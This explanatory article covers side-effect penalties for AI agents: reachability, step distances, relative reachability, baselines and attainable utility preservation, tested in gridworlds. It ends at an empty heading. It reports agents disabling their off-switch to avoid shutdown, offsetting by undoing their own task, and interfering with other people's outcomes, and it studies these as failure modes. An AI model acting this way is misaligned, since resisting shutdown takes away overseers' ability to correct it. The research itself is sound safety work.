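# Reachability and learned step distances as tools for limiting agent impact

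## Reachability, step distance and side effects

An artificial agent can carry out its task correctly and still do damage on the way. AI safety researchers call such damage a side effect, meaning a change to the environment that the task did not require. One family of methods for limiting side effects is based on how the agent's actions affect its later options. The designer can penalise actions that make other states of the world hard or impossible to reach, or let the agent pursue only goals that it can both reach and return from. Both approaches need an estimate of how many steps separate one state from another, and outside toy worlds the agent has to learn that estimate from experience.

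In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a robot must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The example used from here on is a household robot that must cross a living room containing several vases, where the quickest route to the far door runs through one of them. Current benchmarks still have a similar structure. Most tasks in *OopsieVerse* (2026), a simulated test suite for household robots, have an easy, tempting strategy that completes the goal but risks damage, and a safer one that usually takes more care.

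### Why a list of prohibitions fails

A negative reward for breaking a vase works only if the designer thought of vases in advance. Amodei and colleagues point out that there are many kinds of "vase", since the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. The hazards in *OopsieVerse* include slammed doors, water poured near electronics and objects handled close to a flame. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small grid-based test environments, says that listing such constraints explicitly is labour-intensive and brittle. Anything left off the list carries no penalty, so an optimising robot will cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

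In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) split the reward into two parts. One part concerns the task, which the designer can specify fairly easily because the robot was built for it. The other concerns how the robot should behave in its environment whatever the task, and is harder to specify because it has to cover everything else that could happen. They compare this difficulty with the frame problem in classical AI, the problem of stating all the things that an action leaves unchanged.

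A crude way to limit side effects is to penalise an agent according to how far the present state differs from the initial one. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot under this penalty would resist every source of change, including other people's actions. The penalty also depends heavily on how the designer describes the state, because a spinning fan can count as either a constant feature of the room or a constantly changing one.

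A better candidate considers what the robot can still do afterwards. The robot can push a displaced chair back, but it may have no way to restore a smashed vase. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) explains that this difference matters because somebody may later want another task done in the same room, such as putting flowers in the vase, and breaking the vase rules out every task that needs it. The designer does not know which tasks will come up, but can have the robot keep as many states as possible within reach. Relative reachability builds on this idea by averaging the loss of reachability over all states. Attainable utility preservation also builds on it, by penalising changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other rewards. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation.

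The substitute assumes that people have already arranged the room more or less as they like it. If the room is on fire, preserving the options currently available is poor guidance. The substitute also still requires some human judgement. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind said it was probably impossible to make a useful impact measure that is independent of what people value. The approach replaces an endless list with a general rule, and designers can still account for human preferences in how they describe and weight the states.

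### The vocabulary of decision processes

To calculate anything, the designer has to turn the room into a mathematical object. The usual choice is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In the living room, a state records where the robot is and what condition each vase is in. (If the description omits scratches on the floor, no calculation over states will protect the floor.)

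A policy is a rule that picks the robot's action in each state, possibly at random. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every time step of delay, so later rewards count for less. The value function gives the total discounted reward the robot can expect from a state under a given policy. The optimal value function gives this total under the best policy. A Q-value is the expected total discounted reward when the robot first takes a specified action and then follows the policy. The no-op is the action of doing nothing for one time step. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give it the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

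### From reachability to step distance

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x;y) = max over policies of E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps that the robot takes to reach y from x, and E denotes the average over chance events. If the robot is already at y, then N = 0 and R = 1. If it can never get there, N is infinite, γ^N is 0 for any γ below 1, and R = 0. The γ in this formula need not equal the one that discounts the task reward.

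Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, restate the definition as an optimal value function for a special reward, worth 1 at y and 0 everywhere else. This is more than a change of wording, because it lets a builder compute reachability with the ordinary machinery for value functions. For x different from y, the calculation proceeds one step at a time:

R(x;y) = γ · max over actions a of Σ p(z|x,a) · R(z;y).

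Here p(z|x,a) is the probability that action a takes the robot from x to z, and the sum runs over all states z. For each action, the formula averages the reachability of y over the states where the robot might land. It then takes the highest average and multiplies it by γ to discount for the step.

In a deterministic world, where each action has a single possible outcome, the best policy reaches y in some fixed number of steps d. Then R = γ^d. Taking logarithms gives ln R = d · ln γ, and therefore

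d = ln R / ln γ.

This d is the step distance. With γ = 0.99, a reachability of 0.90 corresponds to about 10 steps, and 0.37 to about 100. The conversion is exact, but at long distances it is sensitive to small errors in R. R falls by almost 0.09 between 10 and 20 steps, but only from 0.0066 to 0.0024 between 500 and 600 steps, so an error of about 0.004 in an estimated reachability can shift the distance by a hundred steps.

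### Why the way back may be longer

Unlike ordinary distance, step distance often depends on direction. Suppose a robot is three steps from a vase. It can reach the state "vase broken" in three steps, which gives a reachability of 0.97 at γ = 0.99. The return distance, the number of steps from the later state back to the earlier one, might be 300 if the robot has glue, which gives a reachability of 0.05. If the robot has no means of repair, the return distance is infinite. *Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mountain, which is harder to climb than to slide back down. This asymmetry is essential for judging side effects, because a symmetric distance would imply that a vase is as easy to mend as to break.

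One property of ordinary distance does survive, the triangle inequality:

d(x,z) ≤ d(x,y) + d(y,z).

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, explain why the shortest distance from x to z is at most the shortest distance from x to y plus the shortest distance from y to z. Going through y is one possible plan for getting from x to z, so the best plan can't be longer. Mathematicians call a distance that obeys this rule but may differ in the two directions a quasimetric, and some neural networks have the rule built into their structure. The rule lets a builder put an upper limit on the length of journeys that the robot has never made. If the robot needs 40 steps to fetch a spare vase and 60 more to set it in place, the return distance is at most 100. The rule holds for distances under the best policy, but Wang and colleagues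 note that distances under an arbitrary policy may break it.

When outcomes are random, the average number of steps observed between two states, a natural measure of distance, can violate the triangle inequality. Akella (2023), in *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, shows this with a toy world in which a robot can take two routes to a goal. The short route passes through a waypoint one step from both the start and the goal, but the robot may fall into a trap after the waypoint. The longer route takes three steps and always reaches the goal. The two legs through the waypoint add up to 2 steps. With even odds at each random step, however, the average from start to goal over all journeys that arrive is 2.67, because the trap removes many of the short journeys from the count.

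Reachability does not have this defect, because −ln R obeys the triangle inequality even in a random world. A robot that heads for y and then for z does at least as well as the product of the two scores, so R(x;z) ≥ R(x;y) · R(y;z), and taking logarithms gives the triangle inequality. Myers and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the successor distance. They define this distance through the discounted share of time that an agent spends at a goal, but with the best policy it equals −ln R.

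### Delay and risk in a single number

In a random world, ln R / ln γ is still a well-behaved distance, but it is no longer a number of steps. With γ = 0.99, if the robot is certain to restore the room in 69 steps, the reachability of the restored room is 0.99^69, or about 0.50. If the robot has an even chance of restoring the room in one step and otherwise never will, the reachability is 0.5 × 0.99, also about 0.50. Most vase owners would see a large difference between a slow but certain repair and an even chance of losing the vase permanently.

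| What the robot can do | Chance of success | Steps if it succeeds | R at γ = 0.99 | R at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure repair, moderate delay | 1 | 69 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Quick repair, even odds | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Sure repair, long delay | 1 | 300 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Quick repair, long odds | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| No repair | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

R mixes delay with risk because the discount factor γ can be read, as Krakovna and colleagues read it, as the probability that the process continues for another step. With γ = 0.99, there is a one per cent chance that everything ends at each step, and R is the probability that the robot arrives before the end. The builder's choice of γ determines how much risk each step of delay adds. An even chance of arriving immediately gives the same R as a route that is otherwise certain to succeed but takes about 7 steps at γ = 0.9, or about 693 steps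 at γ = 0.999.

Combining the probability of arrival and the number of steps in one score has an advantage. In another of Akella's toy worlds, one route reaches the goal in a single step with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent stuck forever, while a second route always takes two steps. Their reachability scores are γp and γ², so the second route scores higher whenever p is below γ. The average number of steps over successful journeys alone is 1 for the first route and 2 for the second, whatever p is. At p = 0.1, an agent that minimises this average takes the first route and gets stuck nine times in ten. The expected number of steps over all journeys doesn't help either, because any chance of never arriving makes it infinite.

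Even when arrival is certain, the converted distance can understate the average number of steps. Akella shows that maximising the average of γ^N is equivalent to minimising the average number of steps when the step count is fixed, but that the two can differ otherwise. Suppose a repair takes either 1 step or 199, with equal probability. The average is 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, the average of γ^N is 0.56, which converts to about 57 steps, so a builder who reads that figure as a typical delay will be too optimistic.

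Setting γ = 1 removes delay from the score. Krakovna and colleagues show that the formula then reduces to the highest probability with which any policy ever reaches y. In a deterministic world, y is either reachable or not. This undiscounted version suits a builder who cares only about permanent damage, and *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) describes side effects in that way. It ignores how long repairs take, so a vase that the robot can certainly mend in 300 steps, or in three million, scores the same as one it never touched. With γ below 1, as Krakovna explained on AXRP, the intact vase is less reachable after a breakage, even a repairable one, than if the robot had gone round it.

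A builder can also measure the chance of reaching a target separately from the expected number of steps when the agent reaches it. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) first maximises the chance, then minimises the expected steps among the strategies that achieve that maximum. In one layout of Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes, the shortest path to the target is 10 steps if slips are ignored, but the selected strategy takes 33.85 steps on average when it arrives. Some of the gap comes from slipping, and some may come from avoiding the shortest path where following it would lower the chance of arriving.

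### The builder's decisions

Lindner and colleagues identify three design choices for any impact penalty: which state to compare the current one with, how to measure the difference, and how heavily to weigh the penalty against the task reward. Naiff and Goel add the choice of model for predicting where an action will lead. If the penalty uses reachability, the builder must also decide which states or abilities to protect and whether delay should count. If the distances are learned, the builder must decide how to test them in places the robot has never been and how cautiously to act on them. A robot that chooses its own goals also needs a rule for which ones to accept.

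## Turning reachability into a penalty

A reachability score has no effect on the robot until it enters the reward. The usual method is to subtract a penalty from the task reward at every time step, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, do:

total reward at time t = r_t − β · d(s_t; s′_t).

Here r_t is the task reward, s_t is the current state, and s′_t is the baseline state the builder compares it with. The deviation measure d measures the difference between the two states, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The builder can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately. In 2019 Krakovna and colleagues revised the paper under the title *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, and traced several kinds of bad behaviour to one choice or the other.

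They prefer a penalty to a prohibition because some tasks require irreversible actions. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid it, however large the reward. Under a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few steps that the robot saves by walking through a vase do not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

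### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which the builder already knows. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency* that even the moving hands of a clock count as a deviation from this baseline.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the robot had done nothing since the start. The clock hands have moved in that state too, so the robot isn't penalized for them. To find this state, the builder has to simulate what would have happened without the robot's actions.

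Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing instead of its last action. This baseline is reset at every step, so the penalty covers only the latest action and is zero if the agent did nothing. If a robot moved a chair ten steps ago, the chair's new position is now part of the baseline, and the robot is no longer penalized for moving it.

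According to Turner and colleagues, each baseline depends on a different assumption about how the world comes to suit its owners. A designer who uses the starting state assumes the room was already in order when the robot arrived. One who uses the inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will put it in order. One who uses the stepwise baseline assumes that people and other processes keep adjusting to what the robot does.

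Resetting the comparison at every step can miss delayed effects. Suppose the robot drops a vase from a high building. One step later the vase is in mid-air and will break even if the robot does nothing, so the breakage matches the baseline and incurs no penalty. An inaction rollout fixes this by simulating what happens if the robot does nothing from a given state onwards. The builder runs one rollout from the state after the robot's action and another from the baseline state, then compares them. The vase breaks in the first and stays whole in the second, so the robot is penalized when it lets go.

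### Choosing the deviation measure

Unreachability measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline:

d_UR(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′).

The penalty is 0 if the robot is already at the baseline and 1 if it can never get there. In a deterministic world with the starting state as baseline, the penalty equals 1 − γ^d, where d is the return distance, so the penalty increases with d.

Relative reachability considers every state:

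d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

For each state x, the formula compares how reachable x is from the baseline with how reachable it is from the present state. If x has become less reachable, the loss counts. If it has become more reachable, the formula records zero. The sum runs over all states, and |S| is their number, so the result is an average loss between 0 and 1. (The 2018 version used the plain sum.)

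Because gains in reachability count as zero, they cannot cancel losses. Krakovna and colleagues criticize a penalty based on empowerment, a measure of how reliably an agent can reach many different states, for letting gains offset losses. A robot that destroyed one object and replaced it with another could keep its total empowerment the same and so receive no penalty.

### Sushi and the incentive to interfere

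In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt moves a dish forward one cell after each robot action, and a person eats the dish when it reaches the end. The robot's task doesn't involve the dish, so the robot should leave it alone.

When relative reachability uses the starting state as its baseline, the robot takes the dish off the belt to avoid a penalty. If the person eats the sushi, states with sushi in them are no longer reachable, and the robot is penalized for that loss even though another agent caused it. Both inaction baselines avoid this problem because the person eats the sushi in them too.

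In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. A penalty or bonus gives the agent a reason to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns more than the default one. Their smallest example has two states. By default the world moves from x₀ to x₁ and can't return, but the agent can hold it at x₀. If the agent gets a bonus for being able to reach states later, it has a reason to do this, because both states then stay available. With γ = 0.99, the agent gains by interfering unless the designer gives x₁ at least 100 times the weight of x₀.

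The paper's solution is to give the agent credit only for future tasks that a second, imaginary agent could also complete after following the default policy. In deterministic worlds, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline. The paper also proves that, in these worlds, the default policy is best when there is no task reward.

The proof does not extend to worlds with random events. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The robot should not interfere in those cases, and it should still avoid breaking the vase in the other nine. This requires a comparison with what would have happened on that particular occasion, not with an average over all occasions. A simulator can replay the same random events for both histories, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

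### Vase and the incentive to undo the task

The Vase world uses the same belt, but the object on it is a vase that will fall off the end and break. The robot earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. In the inaction baseline the vase is broken, so rescuing it makes the state differ from the baseline. If the deviation measure is discounted, the robot receives a small penalty for that difference at every step. It can end these penalties by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

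Experiments in 2018 produced this behaviour with a penalty that measured the distance between object positions in the two states. The robot rescued the vase and then put it back when β was low, and never touched it when β was high, so the vase broke at every value of β. Because this distance is symmetric, it penalises preventing a breakage as much as causing one.

Undiscounted relative reachability avoids the problem because the robot can still break the rescued vase, so the baseline remains fully reachable. Krakovna and colleagues warned in 2018 that a discounted version might bring offsetting back in long episodes, and their 2019 experiments confirmed it. The stepwise baseline also removes the incentive, because once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there.

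### Box and the size of the damage

The Box world, which DeepMind (2017) modelled on the puzzle game Sokoban, tests whether a penalty can distinguish larger losses from smaller ones. A box blocks the robot's way to a goal. The robot can push the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right, where it stays movable.

In the 2018 version, the robot earned 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move. A hidden score subtracted another 10 if the box ended up in the corner. The hidden score was 43 for the safe route and 35 for the unsafe one, which implies that the safe route took seven moves and the unsafe one five. The robot's own reward was therefore 43 for the safe route and 45 for the unsafe one, so the penalty had to outweigh a difference of 2.

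Unreachability can't distinguish between the two routes. Even after pushing the box to the right, the robot can't restore the exact starting state, because pushing the box back leaves the robot on the wrong side of it. Both routes therefore incur the maximum penalty, and the robot takes the shorter one. Relative reachability penalizes pushing the box into the corner more heavily, because a box stuck there makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable. In 2018, it produced the safe route for values of β between 0.05 and 2. A penalty similar to unreachability, for losing the way back to the starting state, did not produce the safe route at any value.

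The same weakness appeared in the 2020 paper's larger puzzles, where the robot has to collect coins that disappear when taken. An agent that gets a bonus for being able to return to the starting state loses it when it takes the first coin. After that, the bonus no longer discourages side effects. The agent averaged two side effects per episode in puzzles with two boxes and three in puzzles with three boxes, as many as an agent with no bonus.

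### Which combinations passed

For the 2019 comparison, Krakovna and colleagues used tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated Q-value for each state-action pair and updates it after each step. They ran 20 random seeds and tuned β by grid search, trying each value in a fixed list. The agent learned reachability from its own experience, with the reachability between two states set to zero until it had connected them, but it had a perfect model of what the no-op does. The 2018 experiments used full knowledge of the environment and five runs.

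The table gives the results for the discounted measures.

| Deviation measure | Baseline | Sushi (interference) | Vase (offsetting) | Box (magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Unreachability | Inaction | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Fail | Pass | Pass |
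| Relative reachability | Inaction | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass |

With discounting, only relative reachability with the stepwise baseline passed all three tests. Relative reachability with the ordinary inaction baseline also passed when discounting was removed, but that version ignores damage that takes a long time to repair.

Unreachability with the starting state as its baseline passes Sushi, but the result is misleading because the starting state is unreachable there whatever the robot does. The penalty is therefore always at its maximum and gives the robot no reason to touch the dish. In the 2018 version of the environment, which had no task reward, a similar penalty for losing the ability to return to the starting state did make the robot take the sushi.

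Turner and colleagues found much the same pattern in their own comparison. Their version of relative reachability, with discounting and the ordinary inaction baseline, passed the Box world and an interference test but failed the offsetting test. The agreement makes a coding error an unlikely explanation. It is weak evidence about larger environments, since both groups used tiny grids, each designed to expose a single fault, and the 2019 agents were given a preset β and a perfect model of inaction.

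### The off-switch

Because relative reachability counts only losses, it can fail to penalize a robot for disabling its off switch, a problem that doesn't appear in these three worlds. Suppose the robot will be switched off in a few steps unless it disables the switch, and it needs more time to finish its task. In the inaction baseline, the robot is off and can reach nothing. If it disables the switch, it can reach far more. All of the differences are gains, so the deviation is zero, and the robot disables the switch without penalty.

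Krakovna and colleagues tested this in 2019. The agent disabled the switch under the versions of relative reachability and attainable utility preservation that penalised only decreases, but not under the versions that penalised changes in either direction. They did not run the stepwise baseline in this world, but Turner and colleagues ran it in theirs and got the same result. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five of their tests with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on changes in both directions, though they did not run that combination.

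Their test also shows that the result depends heavily on the rollouts. A version of their agent that compared only the next step disabled the switch even with a penalty on changes in both directions. A robot that does nothing now could still disable the switch a step later, so doing nothing and disabling it now look almost equally good. In their worked example the penalty is 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the discount factor they used.

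The drawback of penalising gains is that a robot is penalised for mending a broken vase, because the repair makes many states reachable again. In the Vase world, the 2019 paper found that undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline was safe when it counted only losses, but caused offsetting when it counted gains as well. A builder who expects people to use the off-switch should probably accept these drawbacks, since a robot that resists being switched off also resists correction of every other mistake in its design.

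### The price of the tenth vase

Relative reachability penalizes breaking two vases more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues work out the case of two vases that the robot can break but not mend. Their paper does not cover more than two vases, but the extension is short, and the result matters for anyone who plans to use the measure.

Take n such vases and ignore the robot's position. Each vase is either whole or broken, so there are 2^n states, all of them reachable while every vase is whole. After the robot has broken k of them, those k stay broken, and only 2^(n−k) states remain reachable. The undiscounted penalty, compared with a baseline in which all the vases are whole, is the share of states lost:

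d_RR = (2^n − 2^(n−k)) / 2^n = 1 − 2^(−k).

The number of vases in the room cancels out. Under unreachability the penalty is 1 for any k above zero.

| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Added by the last vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Daniel Filan's *Test Cases for Impact Regularisation Methods* (2019) includes a room where the robot has already broken one of two vases, and asks whether it will spare the other. Filan wrote that every method he knew of passed. Relative reachability does pass with two vases, but its penalty for breaking another vase halves each time one is broken. Breaking the first vase adds a penalty of 0.5 and breaking the tenth adds about 0.001, although the owner may value them equally.

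Raising β does not solve this. Suppose that walking through a vase saves the robot 2 units of reward, as the unsafe route did in the Box world, and that the stepwise baseline penalizes it once for each breakage. A β just above 4 protects the first vase, but protecting the tenth requires a β above 2,048. At that level, a single irreversible change that the task requires would bring a penalty of over 1,000 units, far more than the 50-unit reward for the goal, so the robot would do nothing.

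The same arithmetic applies to any feature that can change only once. If the state description includes a vase and nine floor tiles that scratch permanently, the first scratch adds a penalty of 0.5, but breaking the vase after all nine tiles are scratched adds only 0.001. A plain average over states treats a scratched tile and a broken heirloom alike, and it barely penalizes whichever change comes last.

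Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight w_x in the sum, perhaps learned from human feedback. In the vase example, the penalty depends heavily on these weights. If all the weight is on the state with every vase whole, relative reachability reduces to unreachability, and the first breakage incurs the full penalty. If the builder instead gives a weight of 1/n to each of the n states in which exactly one vase is whole, breaking k vases incurs a penalty of k/n, so every vase counts equally. The second set of weights gives a sensible result, but it puts the weight on states that nobody wants, in which all the vases but one are broken. These states matter only because each one stands for the ability to have a particular vase intact, so it would be easier to choose those abilities directly.

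This step requires some judgement about value. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where the penalty depends on the mass of waste released. The controller may pick a reaction that produces a little toxic waste instead of one that produces a lot of harmless gas.

### Delayed effects against offsetting

The stepwise baseline did best in the 2019 tests, but a year later Krakovna and colleagues recommended against it. In their counterexample, a robot has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

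When the robot opens the door, the inaction rollout includes the vase breaking, so the robot receives a penalty. One step later the door is already open and doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the baseline now includes the breakage. Closing the door would save the vase but would not cancel the earlier penalty. If closing it takes even one extra step, the robot walks away and leaves it open. Under the ordinary inaction baseline, the robot never left the house and the vase is intact, so the robot still has a reason to close the door.

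Filan gives a larger case, which he credits to Adam Gleave. A system has nearly finished building a nuclear power plant but has not yet added the safety features. If it stops now, the plant will start up and leak radiation. Under a stepwise baseline, the leak is the default outcome, so adding the safety features counts as a deviation from it.

An agent that closes the door or puts the rescued vase back on the belt is undoing its own earlier action, but only closing the door is welcome. The ordinary inaction baseline creates an incentive to do both, and the stepwise baseline removes it.

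The 2020 paper proposes using the ordinary inaction baseline and letting the task reward prevent unwelcome offsetting. In the Vase world, the designer would reward the robot for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of once for lifting it off the belt. The robot would then lose reward by putting the vase back. The paper argues that designers can't list everything a robot should not do, but they can reasonably say what the task is meant to achieve.

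Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the robot accept new side effects to keep receiving it. Many tasks have no single point of completion, and their reward arrives gradually. And a robot that still receives reward after the job is done has a reason to avoid being switched off. The last objection is the most serious because it reintroduces the off-switch problem in another form.

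Another option is to restart the inaction baseline each time the robot receives a task reward. The rescued vase becomes part of the baseline as soon as the robot is rewarded for rescuing it. The open door stays out of the baseline until the robot reaches the shop, because the robot gets no reward before then. This works only when rewards are rare, because a reward at every step would restart the baseline at every step, making it the stepwise baseline again.

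Lindner and colleagues would prefer a causal model of the environment, which would leave the robot free to undo all its effects except those that follow from reaching the goal. They outline this only for tasks with a definite goal state. For now, a builder has to know which risk is greater in the task. A robot that starts slow processes needs the ordinary inaction baseline and a carefully written task reward. If the robot's effects are immediate, the stepwise baseline is simpler and safer.

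### When doing nothing causes a crash

All of the inaction baselines assume that the robot can safely do nothing. A household robot standing in a living room can, but a car on a winding road will leave the road if the driving agent does nothing at a bend. The baseline is then a crash, and almost anything the agent does compares well with it. In the 2018 paper's version of the example, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Krakovna's 2019 slides, *Measuring side effects*, list the winding-road case as an open question.

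If the penalty also counts gains in reachability, as the off-switch case seems to require, the problem gets worse. Steering round the bend keeps many states reachable that the crash would have cut off, so the agent is penalized for staying on the road.

The 2018 paper suggests replacing inaction with a fail-safe policy that follows the road smoothly, but concedes that this policy is task-specific. Lindner and colleagues also consider a policy that experts know to be safe, but they regard continuous control as an unsolved problem for impact penalties. Starting the comparison from the beginning of the journey does not always help, because if the agent took over from a human driver at speed, doing nothing from that moment also leads to a crash.

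The two groups disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent safe behaviour. The 2020 paper says it should represent whatever happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent is not penalized for events it did not cause. The second view suits the sushi example but not the car example, because the car would still have a driver as it approached the bend if nobody had given the agent the wheel. Lindner and colleagues mention an older baseline that avoids this problem, in which nobody ever deployed the agent. Under that baseline, the human would still be driving in the takeover case, so the builder would have to simulate the human.

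Recent work replaces the no-op in other ways. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related reference value from a 2021 proposal, the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) covers software agents that make payments or deploy code. It uses a contract that specifies which action counts as doing nothing, lists the outside systems that matter, and limits the time and cost of reversal. An action has side effects if it changes the prospects of one of those systems and the agent can't reverse the change on its own within those limits. This test is close to unreachability with a cut-off on the return distance, and the people who write the contract have to make the hardest choices.

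Rollouts have a related weakness even where doing nothing is safe. In the rollouts Turner and colleagues use, the agent takes one action and then does nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that such an agent can consider a jump but not the landing. Any action that is safe only if the agent follows up will look dangerous. They suggest running the rollout with the agent's current policy instead.

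They also warn about chaotic environments, where any action changes later details of the world, such as the weather. The outcome of every action then differs greatly from that of inaction, so the robot either does nothing or, with a lower β, is no longer deterred from doing real damage. Coarser state descriptions partly help. Comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, instead of two particular histories, might help more, but in 2021 Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that did this.

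### The cost of comparing every pair of states

Even with a good baseline and well-chosen weights, nobody can compute exact relative reachability outside a small grid. The formula uses the reachability of every state from both the present state and the baseline. Since the robot may visit any state, the builder needs a value for every ordered pair of states, and finding each value requires a search for the best policy.

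A living room with 100 positions for the robot and 10 breakable vases has 102,400 states and about 10 billion ordered pairs of states. With 20 vases, the number of pairs exceeds 10^16. In the 2020 experiments, the exact version of the future-task method ran out of memory on a puzzle with only three boxes and three coins.

In a large environment the robot may also be unable to reach a given state exactly, even though it can reach one that differs in some trivial way. Krakovna and colleagues offer a variant that gives partial credit for near misses:

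R_δ(x; y) = max over policies of Σ_k (1 − γ) · γ^k · E[e^(−δ(x_k, y))].

Here x_k is the robot's state k steps after x, and δ measures how much two states differ. The credit is 1 when the states are identical and shrinks towards 0 as δ grows. If δ is infinite for every pair of different states, the formula reduces to ordinary reachability. This variant avoids penalizing the robot for trivial differences, but someone has to decide which differences are trivial when defining δ.

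To reduce the number of pairs, Krakovna and colleagues suggest averaging over a set of representative states, and in 2020 they used samples of ten goals. Random sampling gives the right penalty on average, but it can be noisy. In the vase example, breaking the first vase will almost always put at least one of ten randomly sampled states out of reach, while breaking the tenth has only about a 1 per cent chance of doing so. Ten targets chosen deliberately, one for each vase, are enough to register every breakage.

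## Choosing which abilities to preserve

If ten well-chosen targets are enough to detect every broken vase, a builder can choose those targets first and ignore most other states. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) takes this approach. The builder supplies a few auxiliary rewards, used only to measure impact, and AUP penalizes the agent when an action changes how well it could pursue them. The future-task approach rewards the agent for remaining able to complete tasks that someone may set later. With either method, the builder has to decide which abilities matter, and the agent has to learn how much of each it has.

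### How AUP prices an action

For each auxiliary reward R_i, the agent learns a Q-value Q_i(s,a), which assumes that it pursues only R_i after taking action a. Turner and colleagues compare it with the Q-value of the no-op, written ∅, and add up the differences:

Penalty(s,a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|.

Multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten would multiply the penalty by ten without changing what the agent can do. They therefore divide the penalty by the total that the agent could collect after doing nothing:

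Scale(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s,∅).

The agent then maximises

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · Penalty(s,a) / Scale(s),

where R is the task reward and λ sets the weight of the penalty, as β did for relative reachability.

Suppose the household robot has two auxiliary rewards. The first rewards time spent beside an intact vase, and the second rewards time spent near the far door. If the robot does nothing for a step, it could go on to collect 4 of the first and 6 of the second. If it walks through the nearest vase, it could collect only 1 of the first, because the other vases are further away, but 6.5 of the second, because it is now closer to the door. The two changes are 3 and 0.5, so the penalty is 3.5, which is divided by a scale of 10 to give 0.35. With λ = 0.67, the default in the 2019 study, the deduction is 0.67 × 0.35, or about 0.23. The shortcut is worth taking only if the robot gains more reward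 than that from it.

Relative reachability is a special case. The builder gives the agent one auxiliary reward for each state, worth 1 for reaching it, so that each Q-value measures how reachable that state is. If the penalty counts only decreases, uses the ordinary inaction baseline and divides by the number of states, it equals the average loss of reachability from the previous section.

In the example, 0.5 of the penalty came from the robot getting closer to the door, which nobody minds. AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses because Turner and colleagues think of design as a repeated game, in which the designers write a reward, the agent pursues it, and the designers notice a mistake and correct it. This works only if the designers can still make the correction and the agent can still do the corrected task. A penalty on losses alone protects the agent's ability to do the task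 but leaves the agent free to disable its off-switch.

AUP also has a direct connection to return distance. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, consider two states s and s′ between which the agent can certainly travel in both directions. If k is the number of steps in the longer of the two journeys, then for every reward function with values between 0 and 1,

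|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ (1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ),

where V is the optimal value. An agent in the worse state can always travel to the better one and carry on from there, so it loses at most what it would have collected on the way. With γ = 0.99, no value can exceed 100. The two values can differ by at most 9.6 if the longer journey takes 10 steps, and by at most 95 if it takes 300. AUP therefore charges little for moving a chair that the robot can soon push back, whichever auxiliary rewards the builder picked. The result gives only an upper limit, so an irreversible change can still cost nothing if no auxiliary reward depends on it.

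### Random auxiliary rewards in small grids

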